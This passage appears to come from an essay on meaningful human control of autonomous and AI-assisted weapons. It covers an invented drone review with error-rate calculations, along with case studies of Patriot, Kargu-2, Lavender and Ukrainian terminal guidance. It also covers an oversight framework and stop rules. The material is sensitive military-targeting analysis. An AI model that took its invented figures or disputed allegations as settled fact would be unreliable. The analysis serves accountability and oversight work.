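| Closed plain | 45 | 5 | about 43 | about 0.3 | 0.6% |

A narrower area and the patrol's report help because they exclude most civilian vehicles before the software examines any. An officer who marks targets before seeing the labels can have a similar effect.

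The calculation shows a flaw in the ministry's specification. The drone may attack only vehicles that its software rates at least 99% likely to be armoured, but the supplier checked these ratings on a range where half the vehicles were armoured. A rating of exactly 99% was correct there 99 times out of 100, so it multiplied the odds that a vehicle was armoured by 99. Beside the road, only one vehicle in 20 is armoured, so the same rating raises the odds from 1:19 to 99:19, and about 84% of vehicles with that rating would be armoured. To meet the minister's standard there, the engineers have to raise the threshold to about 99.95% on the supplier's scale. They also need a recent traffic count, because the right threshold depends on the share of armoured vehicles in the traffic.

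### Knowing that the weapon works here

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that meaningful human control requires operators to know that a weapon is reliable and suits the context in which they use it. An officer without this knowledge could order a launch that succeeds only by luck. Devitt compares an expert archer, who feels the wind change and waits for a lull, with a novice who shoots without considering the wind. The novice does not fully control the arrow, even if it happens to hit the target.

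The argument draws on a traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. A soldier might believe a man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping him. Even if the man is a civilian, the soldier does not know it, because the organisation also helps fighters. Likewise, a commander who trusts the drone at dusk because it did well at noon lacks a good reason for that trust, even if nothing goes wrong that evening.

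*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) classes this kind of knowledge as indirect control, meaning the trust people can have in a system's performance. Direct control concerns how far the system depends on a person, for example whether an operator can override it. The ministry needs both, because an officer can stop an attack that testers did not foresee, and testing can reveal in advance mistakes the officer might not notice. AP reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said people must have confidence that AI will deliver violence only where they intend it. Devitt's condition is stricter, since an officer can be confident without good reason.

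Officers do not need to understand every calculation in the software to meet this condition. Because 3,000 independent successes are very unlikely to be luck, Buchan's warning that good results without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement" is too strong for places that resemble the tests. An explanation matters more when a commander wants to use the drone somewhere slightly different, because the software may be relying on the background, like the snow in the wolf pictures.

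### The comparison with human soldiers

Armies do not make recruits meet this standard of 3,000 trials without a wrongful shot before sending them to war, yet commanders are usually thought to control their troops. Demanding so much more evidence about a machine can seem unfair, and it may lead to more deaths if the army shells the road while it waits for a safer drone to pass the trials.

The comparison with human soldiers is a good argument against demanding perfection. *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* cites one proposal that a machine should do at least as well as a trained human operator. To apply this standard, the ministry would have to test people and machines on the same scenes, much as Heyns suggested, rather than assume that soldiers do badly.

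However, people have long experience of how other people see and misjudge things, which gives commanders evidence about soldiers that they lack about software. A soldier who can recognise a tractor at noon will usually notice at dusk that she can no longer see it clearly, whereas software may give a high rating to a scene unlike any it has processed before. Drones with the same software version also share the same weaknesses, while soldiers differ from one another. Finally, a drone cannot refuse an order or answer for a crime as a soldier can, so its commander needs better reasons to rely on it.

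### The ministry's review

The ministry appoints a review committee whose members did not work on the specification. The committee can run 900 trials with officers and the drone. The trials take place in varied locations and include many civilian vehicles, because trials with only tanks could not show whether the drone would attack a bus. The invented results are as follows.

| Condition | Trials | Wrongful attacks | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
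|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 600 | 0 | about 0.5% |
| Dusk | 250 | 6 | about 4.7% |
| Fog | 50 | 0 | about 5.8% |

The clean record in fog is the least reassuring, because it comes from so few trials. In separate exercises, the army's own jamming unit ended 41% of the searches, below the 50% at which the ministry had promised to cancel the drone. A real enemy might jam more effectively.

The committee approves the drone for clear daylight only. The approval covers one software version, the two places for which the ministry has set limits, and vehicles without new kinds of disguise. It lapses if any of these changes, or if the country accepts a new protocol on autonomous weapons. The army protests that enemy armour tends to move at dusk. The committee replies that six wrongful attacks in 250 trials are too many, and that the army may apply again when it has a better camera and new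 results.

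## Watching whether control holds in use

The review committee approved the drone after trials in which the officers were rested and knew testers were watching. In a war, an officer who has ordered thirty justified attacks may look less closely at the next vehicle, and a brigade under pressure may ask for longer searches. Control can weaken in these ways without anyone breaking a rule, so the ministry needs to notice when its officers still approve every attack but no longer control the weapon.

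### Signs that control has become nominal

An outsider can look for four signs in a unit's records.

| Sign | What to measure | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People approve attacks within seconds | Time between first seeing a target and giving the order | Someone studied the target beforehand, or it is an incoming missile |
| Almost nobody refuses | Share of proposals refused, next to the known error rate | Nearly all the proposals are right |
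| Limits widen without review | Every change to the area, duration, thresholds or accepted civilian harm, and who made it | A reviewer would have agreed to the change |
| Nobody can explain a strike | Whether those involved can say why they attacked this target at this moment | The fighting destroyed the records |

A low refusal rate means little unless we know how often the proposals are wrong. If one proposal in ten is wrong and officers refuse one in a hundred, they approve nine wrong targets per hundred proposals even if every refusal is correct. If only one proposal in a thousand is wrong, the same refusal rate is not alarming.

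The test for an officer's explanation of a strike has to be strict. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* treats knowledge of the weapon as the first basis of control, and lists an incomplete understanding of the system and automation bias among the ways to lose control. An officer with either problem can still say that the software gave the vehicle a high rating, but that doesn't explain the strike, because the same answer would fit every strike the drone has made.

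### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop. Hawley (2017) describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist.

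On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

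The British board of inquiry found a long chain of contributory factors:

- The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training did not concentrate on spotting false alarms.
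- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second way of identifying it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture.

The board called the battery's operation "autonomous" only in the sense that the crew had no direct link to its headquarters. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

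The American investigation found no negligence and found that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)*. The two inquiries' findings are compatible, because a crew can correctly follow inadequate rules. Someone who checked only whether the battery complied with its rules would have found nothing wrong before the battery hit the Tornado.

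Commanders then tried to add a human decision. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only meant to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

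The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Three groups of people therefore gave no more protection than one, because they shared the same mistaken belief. An Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer, arguing that he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

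Friendly aircraft also vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. With so many flights, even a very small chance of misclassifying a friendly aircraft was likely to matter. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit allied aircraft. The board still judged the missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. It recommended more operator oversight and better identification and communications.

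American rules already required "positive human control" over such systems, but in Hawley's experience officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough. A general told him the operator's job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, though Hawley thinks their training is still too short.

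Similar mistakes still happen. In December 2024, an American warship over the Red Sea shot down a US Super Hornet that it had misidentified as a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine. Both aviators survived. The resemblance does not prove that automation was to blame, since people also misidentify aircraft without it.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had pursued retreating forces during fighting in 2020. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. News reports soon presented this as perhaps the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people.

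The panel's account does not establish that. It mentions remotely piloted aircraft and autonomous weapons together, and describes what the Kargu-2 could do without showing which mode its users had chosen. It also does not identify anyone a Kargu-2 killed without a person's approval. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to order the attack. STM has an interest in saying so, but five years later experts still knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly.

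No one can check any of the four signs in this case without the operators' records. Wreckage can show the type of munition but rarely whether someone confirmed the target. If the ministry's drone did not record each order, the ministry's own investigators would face the same difficulty after every strike.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system that produces information about people suspected of belonging to armed groups. The Israeli military and its critics agree that a person approves each attack, but they disagree about how carefully people check that information.

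The main allegations come from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). According to a central passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The army allegedly knew that about 10% of the identifications were errors, and that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group, or none.

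According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day (2026)*, the sources said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and two of them alleged that early rules accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior operative. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. However, nobody has independently audited the error rate, and the list is not a count of people killed.

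The Israeli military rejects this account. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied "outright" any policy of killing tens of thousands of people. In June 2024 it added that appearing in the database does not by itself make someone a lawful target, and that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes". It also said that when Habsora, a related system for buildings and other objects, makes suggestions, analysts must investigate them independently and obtain an authorised officer's approval.

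These statements contradict the allegations less than they seem to. A database can contain scores, and an army can require an independent check that its officers then carry out in 20 seconds. Six insiders describe similar practices and deserve to be taken seriously, but the 20-second and 10% figures remain allegations because, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out, outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

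Some reporting suggests that limits also widened. Ynetnews relays the sources' claim that the military approved extensive use of Lavender after a random sample had shown 90% accuracy. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system (2026)*, an interview with the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, Rehak says that Lavender gave everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that the military lowered the score at which a person became a target when aircraft were available but the initial targets had run out. If this is true, the 90% figure would no longer apply, because a sample taken at one threshold is weak evidence about the people added at a lower one, who would probably include more mistaken targets.

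Woodcock and Rehak rely on journalism that uses anonymous sources. Rehak also multiplies the accepted number of civilian deaths by the number of targets and treats the result as a minimum death toll. The reported figures were upper limits on the harm an officer could accept, so a minimum cannot be calculated from them.

Data quality is a separate problem. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Some military publications it examined treat frequent changes of phone or address as grounds for suspicion, though it was not clear which data Lavender used. People who have fled their homes also change phones and addresses, so they could be wrongly flagged. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male would not discover the mistake.

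Reviews after the strikes might have uncovered some errors. But according to *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a report by Turkey's state broadcaster TRT Haber, +972 found that by August 2026 the military had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes, and that no senior officer had gone on trial. The report also alleges that the army recorded as a "terrorist" everyone who was marked and then killed. The broadcaster's language is openly partisan, so these claims need confirmation. If the claim about recording deaths is right, the army could not learn its error rate from its own records, because every mistake would be counted as a success.

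Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, but an officer who approves a name without examining the evidence has in practice let the software choose. The officer still has the legal duty to verify the target. People also decided which threshold to use and how many civilian deaths to accept, which is consistent with the argument in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, so a commander cannot blame the software for those decisions.

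### Drones that finish the attack themselves in Ukraine

Many attack drones in Ukraine lose contact with their pilots near the target, because of jamming or because they fly too low for the radio signal. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone on course for the last stretch.

A 2025 report for the think tank CSIS estimated the success rate of ordinary attack drones at 10 to 20%, and that of drones with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80%. In July 2025 the company Auterion promised to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. Both sides in the war change their drones and jammers so often that the 2025 success rates may not hold for 2026.

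A drone like this is not an autonomous weapon under the functional definition as long as the pilot chooses the target. It would become one if the software could pick or switch targets after losing contact. A quick decision doesn't necessarily mean the pilot's control is nominal, since the pilot may have followed the vehicle for several minutes. But once the link is lost, nobody can respond to a surrender or a passing civilian. This loss of control lasts seconds rather than the length of a search, so it is closer to the flight of a shell than to the ministry's original proposal.

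A high hit rate does not show how well people choose targets. To judge control, an investigator would also need to know how often the software drifted to another object.

### The 2026 war with Iran

Much less is known about the 2026 war with Iran. When the Geneva talks resumed in March, concern was growing about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Iran, the Gulf, Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. "Semi-autonomous" implies that people still had a part in the attacks, but it does not show how long they looked at a target or how often they rejected one. American units had the Maven targeting software, but its speed is not evidence that anyone skipped the checks in Iran.

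The table separates what the cases establish from what is still in doubt.

| Case | Kind of system | Established | Alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Autonomous weapon when in automatic mode | Two allied aircraft destroyed; about a minute to decide on the Tornado; crews trained to trust the system | How much the second crew understood when its launcher fired |
| Kargu-2, Libya | Loitering munition; the mode used is disputed | A UN panel reported its use | Whether any attacked without a person's approval |
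| Lavender, Gaza | Decision support | The military uses it to cross-reference intelligence on people | Checks of 20 seconds, 10% errors, lowered thresholds |
| Terminal guidance, Ukraine | Usually guidance towards a target that a person has chosen | Software can complete an attack after the link fails | How often it strikes something else |
| War with Iran, 2026 | AI-assisted and semi-autonomous weapons | Their use has caused concern | Review times, refusals and errors |

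The Patriot case is the best documented because the armed forces involved had lost their own people and allies, and they held inquiries and published some of the findings. There was no comparable inquiry for civilians in Gaza or soldiers in Libya. A state that wants to know whether its control holds in use therefore needs to start a review regardless of who has died.

### Oversight before, during and after use

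Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum propose a framework for such oversight. They define accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences. Unlike blame, accountability does not presuppose that anyone did wrong, so even an officer who acted carefully owes an explanation.

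They see three ways in which this relationship can fail. A technical gap arises when nobody can retrieve information about what the machine did. A socio-technical gap arises when the information exists but the operators lack the skill or motivation to interpret it. A governance gap arises when the operators could give an account but no institution presses them for one. These gaps concern whether anyone can find out what a weapon did and has to answer for it, whereas philosophers have debated whether anyone can fairly be responsible for it.

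The framework divides oversight into the same three layers and into the periods before, during and after a weapon's use, which gives nine places where a check can exist or be missing. The ministry's staff record which of these checks exist for the drone.

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: the machine | Target profile, rating threshold and software version | Live picture, and an automatic stop when the link fails | Pictures, ratings and orders that an investigator can retrieve |
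| Socio-technical: people and the machine | Training, limits on area and time, a traffic count | An officer who can refuse any attack | A report in which the officer and the commander explain the strike |
| Governance: institutions | Weapons review and the minister's regulation | Empty | The prosecutor, the review committee and parliament |

Verdiesen and colleagues found the same gap in the academic literature. In Dutch military practice, the process for selecting and planning targets fills it, but the armed forces run that process themselves and no independent institution monitors it. They found a second gap with autonomous weapons, because the operator no longer controls the weapon's individual actions during the mission. This gap is smaller for the ministry's drone, since an officer must order every attack.

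Dutch procedure is stronger after an attack. Soldiers file a report each time they use a weapon, and it goes through the military police to the public prosecutor. Reviews of whole missions have less effect on later missions. Often nobody feeds their findings into the next mandate, partly because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while each country conducts its own review.

The framework has only been worked through on paper. It can reveal a missing check, but it provides no evidence of how many wrongful strikes a new check would prevent. An independent monitor could slow down an army or leak its secrets, so the staff choose a modest version. The office outside the brigade receives the times, orders and changes to limits at the end of each day, but no live pictures. It cannot interrupt an attack, but it can suspend a unit before the next day's searches.

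### A wrongful strike beside the road

In the invented example, war breaks out. On a clear afternoon, after five weeks in use, the drone destroys a tractor pulling a covered water tank and kills three people from one family. The brigade first reports that the drone hit an armoured vehicle, but the observation post reports a tractor. The military police obtain the outside office's copy of the record, and the prosecutor receives the key to the recording.

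| Time | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| 14:20 | A picture of the search area shows no civilians |
| 14:23 | The captain orders a ten-minute search and writes why the area is suitable |
| 14:29:00 | The vehicle appears on the officer's screen |
| 14:29:20 | The observation post reports a tractor to the brigade's radio desk |
| 14:29:41 | The officer orders the attack; the software has rated the vehicle above the threshold |
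| 14:29:52 | The drone hits the tractor |
| 14:33 | The radio desk passes on the report |

The operation stayed within every limit. The picture was three minutes old when the search began, the officer took more than the required 40 seconds, and the threshold was the one approved in the review. As with the Tornado, an inquiry that checked only compliance would end here.

The prosecutor learns more from the earlier records. In the first week, officers took a median of 70 seconds before ordering an attack. By the fifth week this had fallen to 42, so they were just waiting out the required minimum. The software blocked 5% of their orders in the first week because its rating of the vehicle was too low, and 25% in the fifth. Officers explain that they had started marking anything large and leaving the software to catch the mistakes. The ministry had required two independent judgements, but the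 officers had largely stopped making theirs. The captain's two sentences about the area are identical to those he wrote for his previous eighteen launches.

A technical examiner who works for neither the army nor the supplier runs the recorded picture through the same software version and gets the same high rating. She finds no tractor with a covered tank among the supplier's test scenes, so the captain could not have learned of this risk from the error figures he received.

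The prosecutor also has to decide whether the officer was careless. Knowing that a family died makes it seem obvious that the vehicle was a tractor, and Hawley saw similar hindsight in the Patriot reprimand. So ten officers from another brigade judge the recorded scene, shown among other recordings, without knowing what happened. Four of them order the attack. This suggests that many colleagues would have made the same error, although the ten were in no danger and knew it was a test.

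The prosecutor opens proceedings against the brigade commander, who had seen the weekly figures and told his staff to keep up the pace. She does not charge the officer. The outside office had the same figures and did nothing, because nobody had told it what level should cause concern. Its director has to explain this to parliament. A named person at the ministry tells the relatives who ordered the strike, what that person saw and what went wrong.

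### When use must stop

Before the war, the ministry had set conditions for cancelling the project, but not for suspending a drone already in service. A stop rule for a single attack is fairly easy to write. The US directive, as Firlej and Taeihagh quote it, requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time to end it or request further input from the operator. It is harder to decide whether to allow the next attack when the army wants to continue and does not yet know what went wrong.

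The staff now write down when use must stop, and for whom.

| What happens | What stops |
|---|---|
| A strike may have hit a civilian, a protected vehicle or a friendly soldier | All drones with the same software version |
| Investigators cannot retrieve the full record of a strike | The unit concerned |
| Someone widens a limit without the outside office | The unit concerned |
| The software blocks more than 10% of a unit's orders in a week | The unit concerned |
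| A unit's officers miss more than 7 reasons to refuse in 50 recorded scenes | The unit concerned |

The first rule covers every drone with that version because they all have the same weakness. The last rule relies on the earlier exercise, in which officers missed 7% of the reasons to refuse. Officers who still miss 7% will miss more than 7 out of 50 in a test only about 2% of the time, so the rule seldom suspends a sound unit. If the share they miss has risen to 20%, one test will detect it about 81% of the time. Officers may try harder in a test than on a mission, so the staff also use the figures on blocked orders.

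The army objects that an enemy could ground the drones by falsely reporting civilian deaths, and that soldiers may die while the drones are grounded. This is a reason to keep the first suspension short. The outside office has 48 hours to check the record. It can release the drones if it rules out a software fault; otherwise they stay grounded. The brigade has no say in the decision. If it shells the road instead of using the drones, the same legal duties apply.

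The Patriot case supports stopping after the first serious error. Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by adding a step that one of their own officers misunderstood, and the Air Force did not withdraw the authority to fire until a second aircraft was lost. A full suspension would have left troops less protected from real missiles. The ministry's drone is used against vehicles that the army can usually attack in other ways, so the ministry can accept a suspension more easily.

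In the tractor case, the examiner cannot rule out a software fault, so the review committee withdraws its approval for the road and sends the recorded scene to the supplier. The corrected software will need new trials and a new review before any drone flies there again.
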